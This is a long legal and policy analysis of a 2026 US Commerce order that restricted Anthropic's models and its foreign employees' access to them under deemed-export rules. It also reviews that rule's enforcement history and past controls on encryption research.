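The legal case for control is stronger for an engineer who works directly on the weights. She may be able to open the file, copy it and run the model without safeguards. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard essay also distinguishes employees who use the weights from ordinary users. Someone could still object that weights resemble object code, but the cloud opinions would not help her, since she is not using a remote service as a customer does.

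That argument covers only part of the workforce. A foreign recruiter who uses Fable 5 to draft emails types in a prompt and reads the reply, as a customer does. If the customer does not need a licence, she should not need one either. An order limited to foreign staff with access to the weights would have been much easier to defend in court and would have left the public product running, but it would not have addressed the jailbreak.

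Rozenshtein warned that controlling those engineers could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Any of them on work visas could presumably no longer test a repair on Fable 5 itself. The company still trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests, and had the fix ready within three weeks, though the order may have slowed the work.

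The number of people who lost access is unknown because the labs do not publish what share of their staff are foreign nationals. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported on the first night that many Anthropic employees were foreign nationals. NDTV, relaying New York Times reporting, described panic across the company and said that many workers still did not understand the reasons nearly a week later. Neither report says which projects stopped or whether anyone resigned.

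Anthropic could have applied for licences for its engineers, but this would have been slow. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a deemed-export application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Instead, the second letter let all of Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 immediately, treating Canadian and Chinese citizens alike. In practice, Commerce had returned to the approach of entry 4E091, which exempted a US lab's permanent staff.

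Commerce included the employees in an emergency order, then stopped applying it to them for the more sensitive model two weeks later, while most customers were still cut off. It apparently did so without asking for individual checks. Officials may have decided that the staff posed little risk, or that they needed the staff's help to solve the problem.

### Talk of a wider ban

The order alarmed people at other labs, partly because officials had considered something similar. According to Just Security, The Information reported that members of the administration had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Objections from industry kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. A presidential memorandum around the same time instead offered labs government help vetting their staff.

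An industry-wide ban would affect a large share of AI researchers, though the exact share is unknown. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Fewer would need licences, because that figure includes naturalised citizens, green card holders and Americans with foreign degrees. In its first-night report, Semafor asked whether developing frontier models would remain legal at all, given how many foreigners work on them.

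The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at first, rather than sending it a similar order, and OpenAI agreed. For customers, the request had much the same effect as the licence requirement, at least for a while. But OpenAI's public explanation concerned who could use the product and did not mention removing access from foreign staff.

### Congress and the courts

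The House members' other questions were about whether the order followed any standard. They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the restrictions. They also asked whether Anthropic had received a fair chance to fix the problem first. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick issued his partial exemption.

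At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which, by Anthropic's account, had a high opinion of the safeguards. The two statements could both be true, since good safeguards may still leave a risk that officials won't accept, but Kessler did not explain how they fit together.

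The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

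Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and no ruling on its legality seems to have followed. Federal courts do not normally decide whether to strike down a withdrawn order. They sometimes make an exception when the government has stopped voluntarily and could start again. Lutnick's statement that he might reimpose the controls would have supported an exception, but Legion had got back what it wanted.

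Even if Legion had won, the ruling might not have settled much for Anthropic's employees. Legion's strongest argument was that remote use is not an export, and a judge could have agreed without addressing engineers who handle the weights. Anthropic was better placed to raise that issue, but it complied and negotiated. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next release has little incentive to sue, so this kind of order may be hard to test in court even when its legal basis is doubtful.

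### Using the power again

Officials have since treated the episode as a useful precedent. The June executive order set up a voluntary programme in which labs may show new models to the government before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next lab cooperate with it, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

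In an October interview with The Information, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. He said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

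These remarks could create legal trouble for the government. Section 744.22(b) concerns the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, not a company's refusal to cooperate with officials. The two may overlap if the company refuses to fix a dangerous flaw. But if Commerce sent another such letter, the company's lawyers could quote Michael to argue that the stated risk was a pretext.

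Mayer Brown proposes that BIS instead define the abilities that worry it and put models that have them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know in advance which models were covered. The entry could also include an exemption or a reporting requirement for staff from the first day, so they would not have to wait for a second letter. Kessler, however, told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

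### What the staff already knew

If the Chinese engineer in the earlier example, who was on a work visa, had worked at Anthropic in the week after Lutnick's first letter, the company would have needed a licence to give her the weights of Mythos 5. It would probably not have needed one to let her read the model's training log or hear from a colleague why an earlier run failed, because Lutnick had restricted "the Mythos or Fable models" and not the technology for developing them.

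If she had helped to train Mythos 5, the order also let her apply everything she had learned to Anthropic's next model. It would not have stopped her from resigning and joining a lab in London or Shanghai. Her confidentiality agreement and trade secret law would have limited what she could use there, but neither depends on her nationality or on a BIS licence.

The order gave equally little protection to the safety secret that had prompted it, because Commerce restricted the model but did not restrict the jailbreak. The letter would not have stopped a colleague from describing the whole method to her in the office, but it would have stopped her from trying it on Fable 5 to see whether a repair worked. Access to the model mattered more to someone trying to fix the safeguards, while the description was the valuable part for anyone who wanted to misuse the model after its return.

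Lutnick could have written a broader letter that also covered the technology for developing the models. Her colleagues would then have had to stop discussing much of their work with her. But the deemed-export rule applies when technology is released, and she had received most of what she knew when no licence was required. BIS could have required a licence before she passed that knowledge on to another foreign person, but it could not take the knowledge back. She still knew how she had helped to build Mythos 5 during the two weeks she was without it, before Commerce restored her access on 26 June.

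## The enforcement record of the deemed-export rule

Before June 2026 BIS had never enforced the deemed-export rule on an AI model, but it had spent about three decades applying the rule to engineers at chip, telecoms and aircraft companies. Those engineers also learn a lot at work that nobody writes down. If BIS has managed to control what they learn, it might be able to do the same in an AI lab. Its record is hard to judge because the available counts cover licences and fines, and nobody can count unreported conversations.

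### Who gets a licence

Commerce rarely refuses to license a deemed export. It approved 822 of 825 requests in 2001. In 2020 it denied 3 of 482 applications to share technology with Chinese citizens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). In 2022 officials denied or returned about 26% of 5,064 applications involving China, according to Shepardson's *US closely scrutinizing export requests to China* (2023), but that total mixes deemed exports with ordinary shipments, and officials often return an application because it is incomplete or unnecessary.

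The refusal rate, which is below 1%, probably understates the rule's effect. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out that companies seldom apply for an export licence when they expect a refusal. An employer who doubts that officials will approve a licence for an Iranian engineer can hire somebody else or give her different work, and neither decision appears in the statistics. Commerce also attaches security conditions to almost every deemed-export licence to keep the employee away from technology that the licence does not cover.

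Most of the people who need licences come from a few countries. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, Commerce licensed releases to 3,985 people, about 660 a year, and 55% of them came from one country, according to the public version of GAO's *Export Controls* (2011). That version does not name the country, but it is almost certainly China. In fiscal 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licences of all kinds for China, and by its figures 40% of them, or about 310, were for deemed exports. More than 80% of the licences from 2004 to 2009 were for computers, electronics, or telecommunications and information security, so they went to workplaces that had a fair amount in common with an AI lab.

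The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published separate deemed-export statistics for years up to 2022, but its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives only totals for all exports. It reports about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, which took 62 days on average. The average was 39 days in fiscal 2002, 30 in 2011 and 23 in 2020, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise*. A 43-day government shutdown accounts for some of the delay in 2025, but the average for 2024 was already 60 days. An industry survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), describes much longer waits, with applications pending for one to two years.

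An employer may need to renew or extend a licence while the employee is still there. In about 2003, when the standard licence lasted two years, roughly 30% of deemed-export applications were for renewals or for permission to share more advanced technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that employees were waiting longer than two years for permanent residency while the technology advanced. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where an engineer whose licence described the training methods of January might need a new one by the summer.

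### One licensed worker for every 330 visas

GAO compared deemed-export licences with H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled jobs. It counted H-1B approvals in engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences for citizens of 13 countries that raised security concerns.

| Fiscal year | People covered by deemed-export licences | H-1B approvals in technical fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 655 | 165,804 |
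| 2005 | 375 | 156,969 |
| 2006 | 452 | 185,243 |
| 2007 | 556 | 204,095 |
| 2008 | 572 | 193,821 |
| 2009 | 568 | 142,758 |

Over the six years, employers got licences for 3,178 people from these countries, and the government approved about 1.05 million visas. That is one licensed person for every 330 visa approvals.

The gap does not prove that employers broke the law. Most technical jobs involve no controlled technology, and a licence exception covered some releases to citizens of three of the countries. The visa figures may also count some people more than once while leaving out students and people on other visas. Commerce told GAO that 0.3% was about right because a similar share of ordinary exports needed a licence. GAO replied that there was no reason to expect the two shares to match, which seems correct, since a job at a chip company is more likely to involve controlled technology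 than a shipment of furniture is.

The size of the gap depends on what share of the jobs needed a licence. If it was one in 330, employers obtained every licence they needed. If it was one in 100, they should have obtained licences for about 10,500 people and did so for fewer than a third of them. Nobody had checked enough jobs to know the share. GAO recommended that Commerce find out, and Commerce agreed.

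Employers apparently paid attention to nationality, which is some evidence that they were not simply ignoring the rule. One country, presumably India, received about 818,000 of the visas, but licences covered only 444 of its citizens, or one for every 1,840 visas. For another country, probably China, the ratio was one for every 68. Part of the difference may come from the licence exception or from the kinds of jobs people did.

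Suppose BIS put the technology for training frontier models on the control list and required a licence for every nationality. A lab with 5,000 employees, 15% of them technical staff on temporary visas (both figures are illustrative), would need licences for 750 people. That is more than the 660 people a year whom Commerce licensed across the entire economy in GAO's period. One application can name several people, so the lab might file fewer than 750, but officials would still have to review each person's résumé.

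### What the auditors wanted changed

Commerce relies on conditions rather than refusals, so someone needs to check that employers follow them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that Commerce had no programme for doing so. The department's inspector general made the same criticism in a March 2004 report. Its title, as listed by NAFSA, an association for international education, said the controls "may not stop the transfer of sensitive technology". The inspector general wanted officials to visit workplaces, examine every point where a foreign employee could gain access to controlled technology, and check that the employer had a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may have access to what. Commerce started a monitoring programme in fiscal 2006 and ended it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and competing priorities. It had not replaced the programme when GAO reviewed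 the controls again in 2011.

For its second audit, GAO analysed the licence and visa data and interviewed officials and representatives of 33 companies, universities and other organisations in four cities. The sample was not random, so it cannot show how common a problem was nationally. Most representatives believed that many small and medium-sized companies did not know the rule existed. Commerce had planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008, but reached about 11% of them. All three people it had hired under a related initiative had left.

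Commerce had also largely stopped searching visa applications for employers who should have applied for licences. It screened about 54,000 applications from abroad in fiscal 2001 and 150 in fiscal 2009. It told GAO that following leads produced better investigations, but gave no documents to support this. Its position has some merit, because the 54,000 applications had produced only about 160 referrals to field offices, and an application form is a poor guide to what someone will learn in a job.

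The auditors had more success with a different use of immigration records. They had urged Commerce to work with Homeland Security, which proposed adding an export-control question to the form that employers file for foreign workers. By fiscal 2011 the question was on the form, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was explaining it to immigration specialists, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011*. Every employer who files the form now has to consider whether the new employee will need a licence. This is probably the most useful reform to come out of the audits, though it relies on the employer to answer correctly, and the employer cannot anticipate what the employee will hear after moving to another team.

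Another recommendation concerned training. The control list often covers technology for the "use" of a machine, which Commerce interpreted to mean information needed for six activities together: installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. Someone who learned only how to operate the machine had not received "use" technology. The inspector general objected that foreign staff often pick up controlled information while being trained to run equipment. After asking for public comments, Commerce confirmed in 2006 that all six activities had to be present. It sensibly wanted to let foreign researchers operate machines without learning enough to copy them, but this meant accepting that a person could become very skilled at running a machine without any release taking place.

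The clarification did not prevent confusion even inside the government. The National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed-export licences based on Commerce's guidance. Commerce spent 17 months processing them and then told the agency that it did not need to apply.

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, an outside panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, reviewed deemed-export policy in 2007. Commerce had cited the panel's creation as part of its response to an earlier GAO recommendation about universities. The panel accepted that the rule could keep advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries, but it thought the existing system was no longer effective and should be replaced. It wanted a shorter control list that outside experts would review regularly, easier treatment for trusted employers, and an assessment of a person's foreign ties that went beyond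 their latest passport. Commerce created a standing committee on emerging technology but kept the passport test. The panel's approach would have been closer than that test to the vetting that the 2025 rule on model weights required for data centres abroad.

In 2022 BIS exempted some deemed exports from new licence requirements for advanced chips, partly because it reasoned that companies already have a commercial reason to guard their technology. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) concluded that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases to China. The same auditors had checked 76 of 17,801 approved licences for exports to China and found no improper approvals, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. Officials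 seem to handle the applications they receive competently, but the system is weak when an employer does not apply or does not have to.

### Four company cases

Penalties for deemed exports have been few and mostly small. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, an average of roughly $164,000. The largest fine in GAO's audit was $560,000. GAO does not name the company, but the amount matches a 2004 settlement with Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip maker. GAO also describes a criminal case in which Commerce barred one company and two individuals from exporting for 20 years. The description fits the case of Suntek Microwave, a small electronics company in California.

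| Company and year | What it released | Recipients | How the case began | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suntek Microwave, 2004 | Training in making microwave components | Chinese employees in California | Criminal investigation | $275,000 and a 20-year export ban |
| Lattice Semiconductor, 2004 | Technical data on programmable chips | Chinese nationals | Self-disclosure | $560,000 |
| Intevac, 2014 | Drawings and production data on a server | A Russian employee in California | Self-disclosure | $115,000 |
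| 3D Systems, 2023 | Customers' blueprints | Recipients in China | BIS subpoena | $2.77 million to BIS |

Intevac, which made equipment for producing hard disks, had given a Russian engineer a login to a server that held controlled technology. The company realised that he needed a licence and applied for one, but he could still reach the files while the application was pending. The later releases were harder to excuse because the company by then knew about the problem, and an administrator could have closed the account in a few minutes.

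The 3D Systems case was mostly about ordinary exports across a border. The company sent blueprints for aerospace and military electronics to China to get price quotes for making the parts. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the Commerce, State and Justice departments together imposed more than $25 million in penalties. The State Department's part of the case, under the separate rules for military technology, also covered releases to foreign employees. Sending the blueprints left messages and attachments for investigators to work from.

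Suntek hired Chinese workers and, without getting licences for them, taught them to make a controlled product. It also shipped the components to a Chinese company. The training must have included much demonstration and talk, but BIS could compare what the workers' jobs required with its own licence records, so it did not need a recording. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a penalty for transferring tacit knowledge.

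The Bureau of Industry and Security has become much more aggressive about penalties since then, but not noticeably about deemed exports. In fiscal 2025 it completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, most of it on the chip-design software company Cadence for sales to a Chinese military university. None of the company penalties in its case list is described as a release to a foreign person inside the United States. One criminal entry mentions giving Air Force data to a foreign national. The defendant, Yuksel Senbol, was sentenced to 15 months in prison, but most of the charges against her were for fraud and money laundering.

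### The professor who took his work to China

The best-known prosecution for sharing technology with foreign students took place under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and military technical data. The defendant, John Reece Roth, was a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee who worked with a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on an Air Force project. The project aimed to control the flight of drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing.

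Roth employed two graduate students on the research, one from China and one from Iran, and gave them access to controlled data. The university's export control officer warned him that the work was subject to the arms rules. In 2006 he travelled to China with project documents, and while there he had a student email him a paper through a Chinese colleague's account.

A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegally exporting technical data, and he received a four-year prison sentence. On appeal he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled military items. The Sixth Circuit held in 2011 that they had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the listing, so the export control officer's warning was powerful evidence.

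Roth talked to his students about the project, and his supervision may have taught them more than any one document. But prosecutors could also present a jury with reports, an email, the papers he had carried and a warning he had disregarded. If he had only explained the research aloud and no one had warned him, they would have had to rely on witnesses to establish what he said and what he knew about the law.

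### Does talk go unpunished?

The Lattice, 3D Systems and Roth cases depended heavily on files. The Intevac case was about access to a computer system, and the deemed-export part of the Suntek case was about missing licences. None of the five rested on a conversation alone, but that does not mean companies can let foreign staff hear anything as long as nobody writes it down.

Five cases cannot establish that, particularly since the best-documented cases are the most likely to become well known. Many cases may also involve conversations that do not appear in the charges. If a manager explains a drawing to an employee and then emails it to him, a sensible prosecutor will charge the email. BIS also handles some violations with warning letters. It sent 455 in fiscal 2025 for export violations of every kind, and its annual report does not list what each was about.

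Spoken releases are nevertheless probably underrepresented in the enforcement record. Lattice and Intevac reported themselves, and companies can only report what they know about. A compliance officer can see from a server log that the wrong person opened a folder, but a conversation between two engineers about a failed experiment over lunch leaves no comparable record. Both engineers may consider it ordinary work and see no reason to report it. To encourage disclosure, BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, but this does not help if the company never finds out about the violation.

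Defenders of the rule can reply that a successful deterrent produces few cases. A company that keeps a foreign engineer out of a project meeting until her licence arrives has done what the rule requires, but annual reports don't record this kind of compliance. BIS also puts some effort into prevention. In fiscal 2011 it opened only 34 leads and cases about deemed exports, but made more than 546 enforcement visits to companies and individuals that had not previously applied for export licences. It made more than 658 such visits in fiscal 2020, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021).

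This reply is right about the limits of case counts, and the much higher licensing rate for people from one country, probably China, supports it. It is less convincing for the small companies in GAO's interviews, because a rule cannot deter people who have never heard of it. Frontier AI labs have lawyers and security teams, and after June 2026 none could plausibly claim not to know about the rule. They would probably apply for licences if BIS listed their technology. But the enforcement record provides almost no evidence about whether their engineers would then be careful about what they said to each other.

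Suntek suggests that BIS could still enforce a rule on tacit knowledge by using evidence about an employee's job. If BIS listed the technology for training frontier models, and a lab put an unlicensed Chinese engineer on its main training team, BIS could make a strong case from the team roster, the engineer's duties and the absence of a licence. It would not have to prove what a colleague told her in a particular conversation. This approach would work much less well for an engineer on another team who learned the same thing over lunch, because her job description would not show that she had learned it.

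## Encryption and university research under export controls

Even if BIS could enforce a licence requirement on what engineers tell each other, the courts might not allow it. The best evidence is from cryptography, where the government spent more than twenty years trying to restrict civilian researchers before it largely gave up in 2000. Emil Michael cited encryption as a precedent for using export controls on AI companies, but it is an awkward one for the government. Two federal appeals courts found that the First Amendment protects source code, though one later withdrew its opinion. In 2005 and 2006, universities separately disputed how closely the government should track their foreign researchers under the deemed-export rule.

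### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in a letter that presenting papers on powerful new encryption methods at an upcoming symposium might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the threatened work included research by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford on public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

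Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the IEEE went ahead. Some graduate students had their professors present their papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

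That October a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not say why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

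Secrecy orders can cover private inventions that officials could not ordinarily classify, and they bind Americans as well as foreigners. But the Patent Office can issue one only after someone applies for a patent. An AI lab can avoid an order by keeping a training method as a trade secret, which it may prefer anyway.

The NSA later settled for a voluntary arrangement. A study group made up of academics and the agency's general counsel proposed that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. Authors would be free to ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and the parties reached an agreement on both. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

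Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would work in most other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is much bigger, although a scheme limited to the frontier labs might be manageable. It would still miss most of the labs' training know-how, because they don't intend to submit it to journals.

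### Four pages of source code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. At the time, the State Department controlled exports of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show that a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function.

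He described the method in a paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

The following year President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (which later became BIS), required a licence for most exports to every country except Canada. Publishing software normally takes it outside the EAR, but encryption software remained controlled even after publication. Posting it online counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. A printed book containing the same code needed no licence, though the bureau reserved the right to restrict print that a scanner could easily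 read. It said it was controlling the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not the ideas in it.

The bureau also prohibited Americans from giving technical assistance, without permission, to people developing or making controlled encryption abroad. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself break this rule, but an expert could break it through advice alone, so it came unusually close to controlling tacit knowledge. The government removed the rule in 2008 because the ordinary controls on technology already included technical assistance, according to the Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008). Those controls would cover the same kind of help with AI only if the bureau listed the technology.

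### Code as speech

In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. In their view, the code did not lose its protection just because a computer could run it once another program had translated it.

The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint: Bernstein needed official permission before he could speak. American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

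The majority described its holding as narrow. It did not decide that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. It also left open the possibility of a prior restraint when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would do so.

Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is usually conduct rather than speech because most people want the code for what it does and have no interest in reading it. He thought Bernstein might still win a narrower case about his own academic work, but should not be able to overturn the whole licensing scheme.

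The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so it is not binding in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and Bernstein challenged the new rules too. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that at a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer gave assurances that researchers working together at conferences need not email officials about every change to an algorithm. The judge ended the case the next year without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016) reports that she held that Bernstein had no standing to sue.

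Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. That opinion still stands, but it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

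Junger's victory was also limited. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and that a court weighing the two should consider what the code does. They said the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". They did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules. Neither court had to rule on an engineer explaining confidential work to a foreign colleague.

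### The exemption of January 2000

The Clinton administration announced the policy change in September 1999 and issued the rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad, usually after a single review of the product. Anyone could post free source code online after sending the government a copy or the web address. Commerce Secretary William Daley said he was adjusting the rules to "marketplace realities", according to the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000).

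The government also dropped the licence requirement for foreign employees of US companies working on encryption in the United States. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies share encryption technology with these employees without a technical review, but still required a review of any products the companies developed for sale. The bureau kept its restrictions on citizens of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. China was not among them, so a Chinese engineer in California could work on an American company's encryption without a licence.

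Commerce took much the same approach to AI 25 years later, when it exempted permanent staff from the control on model weights. Both times, it evidently concluded that companies could keep their foreign engineers while the government controlled what left the company. Encryption is the more useful precedent because companies actually operated under that exemption. But it is a weak guide to the risk, since strong encryption was already spreading around the world, whereas the best AI training methods are often secret.

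### Reagan's directive on research

In September 1985 President Reagan signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. His administration was worried about Soviet bloc countries acquiring American technology for military use. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source. According to a 1996 account by the National Academies, the panel also concluded that pursuing security through secrecy would discourage research and ultimately weaken American technology.

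Reagan's policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to classify it. This gave universities a fairly clear rule, because agencies were supposed to decide before awarding a grant whether the work would be secret.

The directive made an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive had a loophole. BIS later relied on the exception to argue that the directive did not override export controls.

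BIS also distinguishes the results of fundamental research from the work that produces them. A foreign student can help write a paper without a licence because everyone involved intends to publish it. But she may need one if a colleague shows her controlled technology during the experiments, such as a manufacturer's confidential machine design.

### Birthplace and the word "or"

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general thought the deemed-export rule was too lax. He wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to improve monitoring and to judge foreign researchers by their country of birth. In *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005), the Bureau asked the public about the country-of-birth idea and about changing "and" to "or" in the definition of "use" technology. The inspector general had argued that hardly anyone performs all six activities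 listed in the definition. With the change, information for any one of them, such as operating a machine, could have required a licence.

BIS received 311 comments, many of them from 88 academic institutions. Almost all the comments on the birthplace test opposed it. Companies and universities said that the test might break anti-discrimination laws, and that choosing a new citizenship is better evidence of a person's loyalty than birthplace is. Several commenters pointed out that the inspector general had not found any illegal transfers of "use" technology.

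The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped both proposals in May 2006. In *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006), it agreed that citizenship or permanent residency was the better test of allegiance. If a person's status was unclear, it offered to consider their family, professional, financial and employment ties. BIS kept "and" in the definition so the rule would still distinguish people who operate a machine from people who could copy it. Some companies had said that changing it to "or" would hardly affect them because they already read the definition that way.

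This reasoning fits AI fairly well. A recruiter who uses a model to draft emails learns how to operate it but little that would help her build another. An engineer who diagnoses the model's failed training runs learns much more, although the relevant technology in her case would be for "development", which has a separate definition. A birthplace test would not have distinguished the recruiter from the engineer. It would have covered an Iranian-born Canadian and still exempted an Iranian with a green card.

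### What universities expected to pay

The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of 160 research universities and institutes, asked its members what the inspector general's proposals would cost. Phillips (2005), in *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls*, reported that several universities expected to spend up to $5 million each at the start and millions a year after that. Universities with a lot of equipment estimated that checking it and applying for licences would take 40,000 to 60,000 hours, or 20 to 30 full-time staff for a year. One had more than 50,000 items that had cost over $5,000 each. Some thought nearly 6,000 people on a campus could need licences.

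These forecasts came from institutions that wanted BIS to drop the proposals. BIS never adopted the proposals, so nobody could compare the forecasts with actual spending. The council admitted that its members could not estimate the number of licences with any precision. BIS accepted that the burden would be substantial, but noted that commenters generally did not say how many machines involved controlled "use" technology.

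The council's explanation of the cost is more useful for AI than the dollar figures. Universities could not predict which student would learn about which machine, because people visited each other's laboratories and joined experiments at short notice. They might therefore have to assume that any foreign researcher could receive any controlled technology. Phillips thought the number of licences might depend more on the number of foreigners on campus than on the number of machines.

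An AI lab where staff share code and discuss problems across teams would have the same difficulty. But it already has confidentiality agreements and locked systems, and can divide up projects in ways that a university would resist. The council argued that security measures suited to corporate research did not suit campuses. Compared with a university, a frontier lab would probably find it easier to restrict files but not much easier to restrict conversation.

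### Publishing as a way out

The fundamental research exclusion does not cover a frontier lab's secret methods, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows NSDD-189 in separating fundamental research from proprietary research. A professor who tests a new training method and plans to publish can use the exclusion, but she loses it if she repeats the same experiment at a company that keeps the results confidential. Universities have a separate exclusion for teaching. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirms that a professor can teach foreign graduate students to design and manufacture very fast chips in a catalogue course without a licence.

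Exempting published research is sensible because a Chinese laboratory can read any method on a public website, so withholding it from a Chinese engineer in San Francisco achieves nothing. But the exemption also lets a company escape the rule by publishing. Suppose BIS listed the technology for training frontier models, and licences and delays for foreign staff would cost a lab $2 million for one method. If keeping that method secret was worth only $1 million to the lab, it would do better to publish. Its staff could then discuss the method freely, and every lab in China could read it.

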